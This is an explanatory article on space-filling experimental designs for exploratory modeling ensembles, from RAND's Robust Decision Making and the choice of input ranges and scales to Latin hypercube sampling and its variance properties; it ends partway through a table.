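# Space-filling experimental designs for exploratory modeling ensembles

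## Exploratory modeling and why its runs are spread out

An exploratory modeling ensemble is a large set of computer model runs whose inputs are spread over the range analysts consider plausible. Analysts use it to learn which conditions lead to which outcomes before anyone has settled how likely those conditions are. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization in California, set out the approach in the early 1990s, and planners have since applied it to water supply, energy and insurance. Analysts often choose the inputs with a space-filling design, which is a list of input combinations that leaves no large part of the plausible range empty.

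A model here is any computer program or set of equations that turns input values into outcomes, which can be written as a function, y = f(x₁, …, x_k). Each input x may be an uncertain quantity, such as future rainfall, or a structural choice, such as which of two equations governs a process. In *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, Pruyt, Auping and colleagues describe models of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa with structural inputs that switched between versions of the core model. A run is one evaluation of f at one combination of input values. The design is the list of combinations to run, and the ensemble is the full set of runs, including their inputs and outcomes.

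The input space is the set of all combinations of input values within the chosen ranges. It is a rectangle for two inputs, a box for three, and a higher-dimensional box for more. Analysts usually rescale each input x, which runs from a to b, as u = (x − a)/(b − a), so that the space becomes a cube with sides from 0 to 1. Many of these models are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same outcome. Repeating a run of such a model adds no information, so each new run should use a new combination of inputs.

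### Predicting and exploring

Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, distinguished two uses of models that people often confuse. In the first, analysts combine what they know in a model and use it to predict how a system will behave. In the second, they run computational experiments to reason about a system that remains seriously uncertain. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, had explained why the difference matters. Digital wind tunnels work because engineers can check them against experiments, but nobody can check a combat model of World War III that way. Without such a check, a run shows only what follows if the model's assumptions hold. A single run is of little use because some of its assumptions are probably wrong, but many runs can show which assumptions change the outcome.

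Exploratory modeling suits situations of deep uncertainty. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define these as situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following: the model that relates the driving forces to one another, the probability distributions of its inputs, or the value of the possible outcomes. The Colorado River is an example. According to the US Bureau of Reclamation, scientists do not know how much or how fast the river's flow will decline, and they do not agree on how to assign probabilities to the decline. The Bureau's analysts therefore simulate each proposed operating plan on 400 sequences of future streamflow, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software they use. The Bureau's draft environmental impact statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS*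 (2026), warned that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilize the reservoirs, a warning that does not depend on how likely such futures are.

Robust Decision Making is RAND's procedure for using exploratory runs to choose between plans. Analysts start with one or more candidate plans instead of a forecast. They run the model for each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each a different combination of the uncertain inputs, and mark the runs in which the plan misses its goals. They then look for conditions that the failures share, a step called scenario discovery, revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best plan in any of them.

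*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a small example. In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water provider in Southern California, wrote a plan that relied on much more groundwater and recycled water but did not account for climate change. Starting in 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan using a model with six uncertain inputs and an ensemble of 200 runs extending to 2030. The agency counted a run as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 runs.

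Three of the six inputs explained the failures, and they did harm only in combination. Precipitation had to fall by 10% or more, the amount of rain percolating into the aquifers had to drop by 3% or more, and climate change had to reduce imported water more than expected. The analysts then tried a version that kept the same early actions but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and adjust the plan if the gap grew too wide. Failures fell to about 30. The agency chose that version and added some early work on recycling and on storing water from wet years, which reduced failures to 25.

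The 120 in the first result is a count over futures that the analysts chose to include. Other ranges would have given a different count, so the result does not mean a 60% chance of failure. There is a separate dispute about whether to attach probabilities to such runs.

### Where the obvious designs fall short

The analysts could instead have done what many modelers do, which is to start with every input at its best estimate and move one at a time to a low and a high value. With six inputs, this would have taken 13 runs and very likely found no failures. The plan fares reasonably well unless all three harmful conditions hold at once, and changing a single input from the best estimates never produces more than one of them.

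Statisticians call this joint effect an interaction. It occurs when the effect of changing two inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, suppose y = x₁x₂ and both inputs start at 0. Changing either input alone to 1 leaves y at 0, but changing both to 1 makes y equal 1. Varying one input at a time from that starting point therefore never shows that y can change.

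The geometry is just as bad. One-at-a-time runs all lie on a cross through the starting point, which *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model (2025)*, a study of a battery model, calls a "hypercross". Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, worked out how much of the space lies beyond it. If the starting point is the center of the cube, every run falls inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. In three dimensions that sphere takes up about half the volume. In ten dimensions it takes up 0.25%, so at least 99.75% of the input space is out of reach. (Any finite list of points has no volume, of course. The percentage describes where such runs could ever land.)

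One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis is still common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and found that 34% used it, though a summary table that sorts the analyses into only two classes gives 42%. The method is adequate if the model is linear, but the reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one paper in ten. Modelers have understandable reasons for changing one input at a time. Any change in the outcome must then come from that input. They also trust their starting point, and models crash more often when many inputs change together. But such crashes are also a reason to change inputs together, since modelers ought to know if a plausible combination of inputs makes the model fail.

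In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed scattering many one-at-a-time sets over the input space and combining their results, which, unlike a single set, picks up signs of interaction. Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, show that random scattering leaves gaps and even duplicate points, and they construct sets that fill the space better. These designs are good for ranking inputs by importance but less efficient for mapping where outcomes change. A set for k inputs takes k + 1 runs, so 200 runs on six inputs allow only 28 sets, and in Morris's basic arrangement every run in a set shares five of its six values with the set's base run.

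A full grid, which combines every chosen value of each input with every chosen value of the others, detects interactions, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten values for each of six inputs require a million runs, which would take one processor almost two years at a minute per run. Using three values per input reduces this to 729 runs, but a threshold between two grid values could then be anywhere in half of the input's range. With 20 inputs, even three values each require about 3.5 billion runs.

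Grids also waste runs because usually only a few inputs have much influence on the outcome, a pattern statisticians call effect sparsity. If only two of the six inputs matter, the million-run grid contains just 100 meaningfully different combinations, each repeated 10,000 times.

Running a model only at the corners, where every input is at its minimum or maximum, takes 64 runs for six inputs. As Bankes pointed out, testing the extremes works for well-behaved models, but in a nonlinear model the outcome may jump somewhere in the middle of a range, and the corner runs would not show where.

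The remaining option is to draw the inputs at random. Random draws vary all the inputs at once, and their number doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. But they cover the input space unevenly, leaving some regions almost empty and others crowded, as *On optimal experimental designs for Sparse Polynomial Chaos Expansions (2017)* notes. If you divide the range of one input into 100 equal slices and make 100 random draws, on average about 37 slices stay empty and about 26 receive two or more draws.

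A second problem with small random samples, as *Rapid Experimentation with Python Considering Optional and Hierarchical Inputs (2025)* points out, is that inputs can end up correlated by accident, and the analyst then cannot tell which one caused a difference in the outcome. Six inputs form 15 pairs, and in a random design of 20 runs, at least one pair will more likely than not have a correlation above 0.4 or below -0.4. More runs shrink these accidental correlations, so random sampling is a reasonable choice when each run takes very little computing time.

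### What a space-filling design offers

Space-filling designs vary all inputs together, as random draws do, but remove much of the unevenness. Yu and Joseph describe the goal as putting runs in every part of the input space and keeping the gaps between them small. *Design of Experiments for Emulations (2025)* acknowledges that this goal has no single rigorous definition. Some designs keep the runs far from one another, and others limit how far any spot in the cube can be from its nearest run. The best-known family, the Latin hypercube, spreads the runs evenly along each input separately. With 200 runs, every input takes 200 different values, compared with three in the 729-run grid.

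Analysts choose a space-filling design before they know which inputs matter. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (Lin and Tang, 2022) recommends this kind of design when little is known about the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The alternative, tailoring the design to a particular statistical model of that relationship, requires parameter values that nobody has before the first runs.

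A second RAND case shows what can go wrong when analysts fix an input too early. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. To examine whether the program would cost taxpayers money, RAND ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 inputs. Two inputs best distinguished the runs in which the program saved taxpayers money from the rest: the likelihood of a very large attack, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to compensate. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that this share would be zero and concluded that the program would be costly. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other value would have reversed that conclusion.

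When runs are spread out, every input changes from one run to the next, so the analyst can't isolate one input's effect by comparing two runs and needs a statistical method to separate the effects. No design with a practical number of runs can fill a space with many dimensions, and Lin and Tang call the attempt "very ambitious, if not hopeless". In six dimensions, 200 runs are about as dense as a grid with 2.4 values per input. If only two inputs matter, though, the same 200 runs can be about as dense as a 14-by-14 grid on those two. The method relies on this effect sparsity to keep the number of runs manageable, so designers care a lot about projections, meaning how the design looks when one considers only some of the inputs.

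Analysts can also explore by directing their runs toward particular cases. Bankes expected them to use judgment to steer runs toward critical cases, and Pruyt and colleagues describe using optimization to search for the worst possible flu pandemic. A directed search needs a target, so an evenly spread ensemble is more useful at the start, when the analyst doesn't yet know what to look for.

A space-filling design also includes many unusual combinations of inputs, which recent work on energy planning treats as a strength. In *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) argue that modelers should use these models to find and test explanations of how an energy system works, rather than present their output as forecasts. Conclusions should hold under disruptive developments as well as central assumptions, which is a reason to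 include extreme but plausible input values. Their example is solar power, which was largely absent from energy model projections around 2000 and is now central to planning.

Their argument is partly arithmetic. With 250 independent, normally distributed inputs, the chance that at least one lands more than three standard deviations from its mean is about even. Similarly, if six inputs vary independently and uniformly over their ranges, all six fall in the middle half of their ranges only 1.6% of the time, so an ensemble clustered around the best estimate examines a small and rather unusual part of the space. Elder and colleagues also warn that several hundred runs can look exhaustive when the uncertainties that matter most were never inputs to the model.

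## Choosing the uncertain inputs, ranges and scales

Before sampling, analysts must choose which inputs to vary, the range of each, and the scale on which to spread its values. These are some of the most consequential choices, because a space-filling design covers only the space they define. In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) applied seven sensitivity analysis methods to three models of rivers and crops. They found setting the ranges "an extremely crucial step" and had to return to it after seeing the first results.

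### Inputs, policy options and constants

RAND's analysts sort the elements of a decision problem into four groups, abbreviated XLRM: uncertainties (X), policy levers (L), the relationships that link both to outcomes (R), and measures of performance (M). *Towards an Analytical Framework for Experimental Design in Exploratory Modeling* (Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan, 2018) limits the uncertainties to inputs that decision makers cannot control and that could significantly change the model's behavior. In TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for exploring travel models, users must label every quantity as an uncertainty, a lever or a constant.

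Whether an input is a lever or an uncertainty depends on who is deciding. A carbon tax is a lever for a finance ministry, but a power company has to treat it as uncertain. In the terrorism insurance study, the compensation a future Congress would pay was a policy, but the Congress of 2007 couldn't set it, so RAND varied it as an uncertain input.

If analysts mix levers and uncertainties in one design, the share of failing runs becomes hard to interpret, since some runs fail because conditions are harsh and others because the plan is poor. A cleaner approach is to build one design for the uncertain inputs and run every plan in every future in it. With four plans and 200 futures, this takes 800 runs, and analysts can compare any two plans in the same future.

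All other inputs stay constant. This is safe for physical constants, accounting conventions, and quantities whose remaining uncertainty is too small to matter, but less safe for values that are fixed only because earlier studies fixed them.

### Setting the ranges

An input's range should start from published estimates and cover all the credible ones, because each study's interval reflects only its own data and methods. If three credible studies estimate an input at 2 to 4, 3 to 6 and 1.5 to 3, the range for exploration should be 1.5 to 6. Averaging the endpoints would give about 2.2 to 4.3, which leaves out part of every study's interval, and people who consider the omitted values plausible could fairly dismiss the results. The range should then exclude physically impossible values, such as a share above 1 or negative rainfall.

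In an early RAND study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, the analysts took a plausible range for each of their model's 30 uncertain inputs from the economics literature. They then kept only the combinations of values with which the model reproduced about fifty years of economic growth and energy market shares. They also ruled out futures in which new technology spread faster than the fastest rate on record, which is debatable because future technology could spread faster than that. The remaining futures still differed by up to a factor of ten in mid-century emissions.

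Ranges that are too narrow leave out possible outcomes. If the Inland Empire analysts had capped the decline in precipitation at 8%, no run would have reached the 10% drop that led to the plan's failures, and the plan would have looked much safer than it was.

Setting each range as a best estimate plus or minus a fixed percentage can produce narrow ranges. Moallemi and colleagues report an objection from hydrology that a combination of values far from the best estimate may reproduce the observed behavior just as well, and bounds drawn around the estimate would exclude it. A fixed percentage also treats well-measured and poorly known inputs alike.

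Ranges that are too wide produce implausible runs, and the share of such runs grows with the number of inputs. If each of six ranges is 25% wider than it should be, only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the runs have a plausible value for every input. If each is twice as wide as it should be, about 1.6% do.

The ranges also affect which inputs appear to matter. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) compares four designs for water users in the Colorado River Basin. One centered on recent conditions, one drew on climate projections, one drew on reconstructions of ancient flows, and the last spanned the other three. Results differed across the designs, both in which uncertainties affected users most and in how robust different users were. The choice of ranges is therefore an assumption that can change the results, even when analysts assign no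 probabilities.

A range that is too wide is usually easier to fix than one that is too narrow, because analysts can discard implausible runs afterwards but can't recover runs they never made. However, Newman and colleagues note that the effect of discarding runs on sensitivity results is still a research question.

### From a range to the interval from 0 to 1

Before running the model, the analyst converts each cube coordinate u into an input value. The usual conversion is linear, x = a + (b − a)u. For a range from a = −3 to b = 2, u = 0.37 gives x = −1.15.

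Damblin, Couplet and Iooss (2013), in *Numerical studies of space filling designs*, point out that this conversion is never the only one possible, and that different conversions generally fill the input space differently. They treat the linear map as a practical default that analysts can replace for a good reason. The most common alternative is the logarithmic map, x = a(b/a)ᵘ, which puts equal numbers of runs in intervals with equal ratios between their endpoints, instead of equal differences.

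For an input that runs from 1 to 100, a linear map puts (10 − 1)/(100 − 1), or about 9%, of the runs below 10. A logarithmic map puts half of them there, because 10 is ten times 1 and 100 is ten times 10. With 200 runs, about 18 fall below 10 under the linear map and 100 under the logarithmic map.

| Input value | Even sampling | Log-even sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 18 runs | 100 runs |
| 10 to 50 | 81 runs | 70 runs |
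| 50 to 100 | 101 runs | 30 runs |

If the plan fails only when the input is below 10, it fails in 9% of the runs in one ensemble and 50% in the other, even though both ensembles use the same model and threshold.

No sampling scale is neutral. Suppose an input is the time a process takes, from 1 to 100 years. Sampling time evenly puts 9% of the runs below 10 years. If the analyst instead evenly samples speed, defined as 1 divided by time and ranging from 0.01 to 1 per year, 91% of the runs fall below 10 years. Sampling evenly on a log scale puts 50% there in both cases, which is a good argument for it when time and speed are equally natural choices of input.

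A logarithmic scale suits inputs that people know only to within a factor of two or ten, especially if the range covers more than one power of ten. A linear scale suits inputs for which an extra unit matters about as much at the top of the range as at the bottom. A logarithmic scale can't include zero, and its lower bound strongly affects where the runs fall. If the upper bound is 100, lowering the lower bound from 1 to 0.01 raises the share of runs below 10 from 50% to 75% on a logarithmic scale, but only from 9% to 10% on a linear scale. If zero is a real possibility, the analyst can add a switch that turns the process off.

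### Structural choices as inputs

Elder and colleagues observe that most energy studies that explore uncertainty vary only the input data, not the model's structure. They also note that methods for varying the structure are less mature. When the alternative structures are known, the simplest method is to add an input that selects between them. The *parameters* module of EMA Workbench, an open-source Python library, accepts categorical and true-or-false inputs as well as real numbers and integers, so the choice between equation A and equation B can be one more column in the design.

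To place a two-way switch in the cube, the analyst uses equation A when u is below 0.5 and equation B otherwise. A Latin hypercube of 200 runs then gives each equation exactly 100. This is awkward with three or more options, because the design places the first option closer to the second than to the third, and the options usually have no such order. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) describes sliced Latin hypercubes, which avoid this problem. Each option gets its own slice, which is a Latin hypercube in the numerical inputs, and the slices together form a larger Latin hypercube.

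Analysts who want to isolate the equation's effect can instead run the same numerical points under both options, so that only the equation differs within each pair. Ross (2026) makes the same point about alternative "worlds" in energy scenarios in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*. In his example, the size of the random shocks changes along with the structure, so a difference between worlds reflects both changes.

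Switches use up runs quickly. Five two-way switches make 32 versions of the model, and 200 runs leave about six for each.

### Inputs that cannot vary independently

The value of one input often limits the values another can take. For example, a minimum can't exceed a maximum, and the market shares of three technologies must add up to 1. The possible combinations then fill only an irregular region inside the cube defined by the input ranges. *Sampling Constrained Continuous Probability Distributions* (2022) describes a computer experiment on television tubes with 23 inputs and 44 constraints of this kind.

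The best remedy, when it works, is to reparameterize, or describe the same possibilities with inputs that can vary independently. For example, the analyst can vary a minimum and the gap between it and the maximum, rather than the minimum and maximum themselves. Time series need similar treatment, because electricity demand in one year depends on demand the year before. Moallemi and colleagues describe building such a series from a fixed starting level and uncertain responses to economic growth and price, and setting a range for each response.

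Another remedy is to generate points in the whole box and reject the impossible ones. This is easy if the analyst can check the constraints without running the model, but it may take many points. In a two-input example from *Constrained Minimum Energy Designs* (2021), only 0.53% of the box is feasible, so 200 usable points would take nearly 38,000 attempts. Deleting points from a finished design can also leave too few of them, unevenly spread (*Design of Experiments for Emulations*). A better approach is to generate a large pool of feasible points and choose a well-spaced subset. *Monte Carlo based Designs for Constrained Domains* (Golchi and Loeppky, 2015) presents a sampling method for filling such pools evenly when the constraints are tight.

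The analyst can also sample conditionally, drawing one input first and then drawing the next from the values still allowed. This discards no draws but can distort the spread. Suppose a minimum L and a maximum H both lie between 0 and 100. If the analyst draws L uniformly from that range and then draws H uniformly between L and 100, about half the runs will have L above 50, although only a quarter of the feasible region lies there. Drawing L as 100(1 − √(1 − u)), with u uniform between 0 and 1, corrects this.

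These remedies are only for impossible combinations. Two fuel prices that have always moved together might still diverge, and an exploratory ensemble should usually include some runs in which they do.

### Screening out inert inputs

Some models have far too many inputs to study them all. Damblin and colleagues describe an ecosystem model with 219 inputs. Screening uses a small preliminary set of runs to find inputs that have almost no effect, so that the analyst can hold them constant.

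Morris's scattered one-at-a-time sets are a standard tool for this. At a base point x, the analyst raises input i by a step Δ and computes the elementary effect,

EEᵢ(x) = [f(x + Δeᵢ) − f(x)] / Δ,

where eᵢ indicates a move along input i alone. After repeating this from r base points, the analyst calculates the mean of the absolute effects, μ*, and the standard deviation of the signed effects, σ. Using absolute values stops positive and negative effects from canceling.

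*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) explains how to classify inputs using μ* and σ. If μ* is near zero, the input is negligible. If μ* is large and σ is small, its effect is roughly linear. If both are large, the effect is curved or depends on other inputs, but the method can't distinguish between these cases. For example, the elementary effect of x₁ is x₂ when y = x₁x₂, and x₁ + Δ/2 when y = x₁²/2, where Δ is the step size. When both inputs range from 0 to 1 and Δ is small, the two sets of effects have almost the same mean and spread. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) adds that the method also doesn't identify which inputs interact.

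The more serious danger is dropping an input that matters only under rare combinations of other inputs. Suppose an input has no effect unless three others are all in the worst quarter of their ranges, which happens in 1/64 of the space. Ten random base points all miss that region about 85% of the time. The input then appears to have no effect in the screening runs, so the analyst fixes it and can no longer find the failures it helps to cause in the main ensemble.

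Screening for main effects alone is even riskier because it assumes that inputs interact only if each also has a large effect on its own. Woods and Lewis cite evidence from industrial experiments that this assumption can fail. An earlier analysis of one 20-input part of the ecosystem model found significant interactions among more than three inputs at once.

Screening makes sense when there are too many inputs to handle. It makes much less sense with ten inputs and a fast model, because a space-filling design loses little by including a few inert inputs. Analysts who fix some inputs can check that decision by repeating several runs from the main ensemble, including some near failure, with the fixed inputs set to other values. If the outcomes change noticeably, those inputs should go back into the design.

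### Signs of a bad range

An analyst can often detect a poorly chosen range by checking where the runs of interest fall. Suppose an analyst divides one input's range into ten equal parts, with 20 runs in each, and counts the failures from the lowest part to the highest: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9, 13, 17. Failures are still becoming more common at the top of the range, so the ensemble can't show whether they level off or give way to a different outcome at higher values. Unless the upper bound is a physical limit, the analyst should extend the range and add runs in the new part.

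A pile-up at the edge of a range can also mean that the scale is wrong. If failures occur only when an input that ranges from 1 to 100 is below 5, even sampling puts eight of 200 runs in that region. Sampling evenly on a log scale puts 70 there, enough to see how the other inputs affect failure.

Implausible values in a model's secondary outputs are another warning. In the crop model that Newman and colleagues studied, some input combinations produced a leaf area index, the area of leaf per unit of ground, above the reasonable limit of 6, so they tightened the bounds on two inputs even though leaf area wasn't one of their main outcomes. They also discuss a more systematic check, in which analysts collect the ranges used in earlier studies, draw new ranges from that collection, and repeat the analysis for each draw to see whether the ranking of inputs holds. They judged that too little had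 been published to do this for their own three models, so they relied on specialists' judgment.

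## Drawing a Latin hypercube sample

Once the inputs, ranges and scales are settled, the analyst chooses n points in the cube, usually starting with a Latin hypercube. First, the analyst divides the range of every input into n equal slices, one for each planned run. Then, for each input separately, the analyst shuffles the slice numbers 0 to n − 1 and assigns one to each run. Last, the analyst picks a position inside each slice, at random or in the middle.

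As a formula, coordinate j of run i is

xᵢⱼ = (πⱼ(i) + uᵢⱼ) / n,

where πⱼ(i) is the slice number that run i received for input j, and uᵢⱼ is the position within the slice, from 0 to 1. For random placement, each uᵢⱼ is a fresh uniform draw. For midpoint placement, they all equal 0.5.

Lin and Tang print an example with five runs and three inputs. Numbering the slices from 0 to 4, it looks like this:

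| Run | Slices | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.9253, 0.5117, 0.1610 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 1 | 0.7621, 0.1117, 0.3081 |
| 3 | 0, 4, 2 | 0.1241, 0.9878, 0.4473 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 4 | 0.5744, 0.3719, 0.8270 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 3 | 0.3181, 0.7514, 0.6916 |

Run 1 received slice 4 of the first input, which covers 0.8 to 1, and a random position of 0.6265 within it. Its first coordinate is therefore (4 + 0.6265)/5 = 0.9253. For each input, the five runs use each slice from 0 to 4 exactly once.

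The slices divide the cube into 5³ = 125 small cells, and the design uses five of them. Shields and Zhang (2015), in *The generalization of Latin hypercube sampling*, count (n!)^(k−1) ways to combine n slices per input across k inputs, or 14,400 here. Each gives a valid Latin hypercube, though some are much better than others.

If the analyst ignores one input, the remaining columns still form a Latin hypercube, as the textbook chapter *Space-filling Design* points out. The sample therefore remains evenly spread along each important input when only a few inputs turn out to matter.

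Placing points randomly within slices makes the average outcome an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole cube. Placing them at the midpoints removes the noise from random positions but can introduce a small bias. For y = x², five midpoints always give an average of 0.33, while the true value is 0.3333. With 200 runs the bias is about two millionths, so the choice rarely matters in a large ensemble.

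### Origins in reactor safety

Helton and Davis (2002), in *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty*, trace the method to a dispute over the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 study of reactor accidents. Critics objected that the study represented the uncertainty in its results inadequately, and the commission and its contractors then looked for better ways to carry uncertainty through large computer models. During this search, W. J. Conover conceived Latin hypercube sampling and described it in a manuscript that he did not publish at the time. The method was first published in 1979, when Conover and two colleagues at Los Alamos compared it with two alternatives (McKay, Beckman and Conover, *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, reprinted in 2000).

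Their test model simulated the pressure in a water-filled pipe during the 20 milliseconds after it bursts. It had four uncertain inputs, including the roughness of the pipe and the number of bubbles per unit volume. The researchers estimated the average pressure from 16 runs, and did this 50 times with each sampling method. They compared Latin hypercube sampling with plain random sampling and stratified sampling. For the stratified samples, they cut each input's range in half, which formed 2⁴ = 16 boxes, and placed one run in each.

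Stratified sampling gave less variable estimates than random sampling, and Latin hypercube sampling did much better than both. Its estimates had roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of those from random sampling. Random sampling would have needed about 256 runs to match that, because its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

### How much precision it adds

McKay and colleagues also proved that, when an outcome is monotonic in every input, the variance of its estimated mean is no larger under Latin hypercube sampling than under random sampling with the same number of runs. An outcome is monotonic in an input if raising that input always moves the outcome in the same direction, or leaves it unchanged, whatever the values of the other inputs. The same result holds for the estimated share of runs in which the outcome exceeds a threshold, such as a cost limit.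 Both the mean and the share are averages over the ranges and scales that the analyst chose.

The reason is that each slice can be used only once. If one run takes a high slice of an input, the other runs have to share what is left, which is lower on average. When the outcome rises with that input, an unusually high outcome in one run tends to go with lower outcomes in the others, and the errors partly cancel. In symbols,

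Var(Latin hypercube mean) = Var(random mean) + [(n − 1)/n] · C,

where C is the covariance between the average outcomes in the cells of two different runs. Monotonicity ensures that C is zero or negative. Hoshino and Takemura (2000), in *On reduction of finite-sample variance by extended Latin hypercube sampling*, later showed that the outcome needs to be monotonic in only all but one of the inputs.

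Many models don't meet even that condition, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the gain. Stein settled both points for large samples in 1987, in *Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling*. His result starts by splitting the outcome into parts:

f(x) = μ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_k(x_k) + r(x).

Here μ is the overall mean. The main effect fⱼ(xⱼ) is the average outcome with input j held at xⱼ, minus μ. The remainder r(x) contains all the interactions. With independent inputs and an outcome of finite variance, the variances of the estimated mean are

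random sampling: (1/n) [Var f₁ + … + Var f_k + Var r]

Latin hypercube: (1/n) Var r + terms that shrink faster than 1/n.

The leading term loses all the main effects, including curved ones, and only the interactions remain. Three outcomes on the unit square show how much the gain can vary:

| Outcome | Total variance | From main effects | From interaction | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
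| x₁ + x₂ | 24/144 | 24/144 | 0 | none |
| x₁x₂ | 7/144 | 6/144 | 1/144 | one seventh |
| (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) | 1/144 | 0 | 1/144 | all |

For x₁ + x₂, the main effects are x₁ − ½ and x₂ − ½, each with variance 1/12, and together they account for all the variation. Some error remains because the points fall at random positions within their slices, but the variance of the mean drops from 1/(6n) to 1/(6n³). With 200 runs, the standard deviation falls from 0.029 to 0.00014.

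The outcome x₁x₂ has mean ¼ and variance 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. With x₁ fixed, the average outcome is x₁/2, so the main effect of x₁ is (x₁ − ½)/2, with variance 3/144. The same holds for x₂. Subtracting the mean and both main effects leaves (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), which has variance 1/144. This is one seventh of the total, so a Latin hypercube of 200 runs estimates the mean about as precisely as 1,400 random draws.

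The outcome (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) consists only of that leftover interaction. Whatever the value of x₁, the outcome averages zero over x₂, so there is no main effect to remove and no gain. Small Latin hypercube samples do slightly worse than random ones. In Hoshino and Takemura's exact formula, the part of a two-input interaction that differs between cells contributes n/(n − 1) times as much variance as under random sampling. For this outcome, the total variance is 23% higher with five runs and 0.5% higher with 200.

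Latin hypercube sampling works well in so many applications, according to Shields and Zhang, because real models usually have substantial main effects. Hoshino and Takemura tested it on a model whose outcome was e raised to the sum of four inputs, estimating the mean, 8.72, from 25 runs. Over a million repetitions, the estimates ranged from 5.0 to 15.3 with random samples and from 7.6 to 10.9 with Latin hypercubes. The Latin hypercube estimates had about one eighth of the variance.

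If the model runs quickly, though, Helton and Davis see little reason to use a Latin hypercube.

### Confidence intervals

The usual error bar for an ensemble average, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the outcomes, assumes independent runs. The runs in a Latin hypercube are not independent, because no two can use the same slice of an input's range. Owen (1992), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Latin Hypercube Sampling*, proved that if the outcome is bounded, the error of the mean still approaches a normal distribution as n grows, with the variance Var r/n from Stein's formula. Later work relaxed the condition to a finite third moment, which allows unbounded outcomes if extreme values are rare enough.

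The standard formula therefore tends to give intervals that are too wide. For x₁x₂ with 200 runs, it gives a standard error of about 0.016, but the true value is about 0.006. To get a more accurate standard error, the analyst needs to either estimate the variance of the interactions alone, which is awkward, or draw several independent Latin hypercubes and compare their means.

The 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository for radioactive waste, took the second approach. According to Helton and Davis, it used three Latin hypercubes of 100 runs each, with 57 uncertain inputs. Three samples are few for this purpose, because a 95% interval based on three means extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, compared with 2.3 for ten means. But dividing a fixed number of runs among more samples gives each sample fewer, wider slices.

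Hakimi (2025), in *Robust Estimation With Latin Hypercube Sampling*, extended the central limit theorem from averages to Z-estimators. A Z-estimator is the value of θ that makes an average equal zero:

(1/n) Σ ψ(xᵢ, θ) = 0.

Choosing ψ = f(x) − θ gives the ordinary mean. Other choices of ψ give maximum likelihood estimates and least-squares regression coefficients. Hakimi showed that, under smoothness conditions on ψ, these estimates are also approximately normal in large samples and have a smaller variance than under independent random sampling. This is useful because analysts often summarize ensembles with a fitted regression as well as an average.

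### The diagonal problem

Since the shuffles are independent, two of them can come out nearly the same. Suppose a design has ten runs and two inputs, and both shuffles produce the same order. The two inputs then rise together, so all ten points lie along the diagonal of the square. Every slice of each input still contains exactly one point, so the design is a valid Latin hypercube, but the two quarters of the square where one input is high and the other is low contain no runs.

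With midpoint placement, this design estimates the mean of x₁ + x₂ exactly, but its estimate for the mean of x₁x₂ is 0.3325 instead of 0.25, which is 33% too high. The analyst also can't separate the effects of the two inputs. The variance theorems still hold, because they describe how estimates vary over all the Latin hypercubes the shuffles could produce, not the error of the one the analyst has.

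A perfect diagonal is very unlikely. With ten runs, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair the values of two inputs, and only two of these are exact diagonals, one rising and one falling. *Space-filling Design* includes a program that draws ten-run Latin hypercubes until the points roughly line up, which took about 4.5 million attempts in the printed example.

Milder versions are common, however. In the five-run example above, the first two inputs have a correlation of −0.79, and Lin and Tang use that pair to illustrate the problem. Such accidental correlations are about as common in Latin hypercube samples as in random samples of the same size. Analysts can reduce the risk by searching the possible pairings for a better one.

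### Averages and regions

The variance theorems concern averages over the whole cube, but analysts doing exploratory work often want to find the region where a plan fails. A plan that fails when x₁ is above 0.7 and one that fails when x₁ is below 0.3 have the same failure rate, so an accurate estimate of that rate doesn't help the analyst tell them apart.

If failure depends on one input crossing a threshold, a Latin hypercube locates the threshold well. With 200 runs, neighboring values of an input are never more than 1% of its range apart, while the largest gap among 200 random draws averages about 3%.

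The advantage shrinks when failure requires several conditions at once. Suppose a plan fails only when certain inputs are all in the worst quarter of their ranges. The table gives the number of failing runs to expect out of 200, plus or minus one standard deviation:

| Inputs that must be in their worst quarter | Latin hypercube | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| One | exactly 50 | 50 ± 6.1 |
| Two | 12.5 ± 2.7 | 12.5 ± 3.4 |
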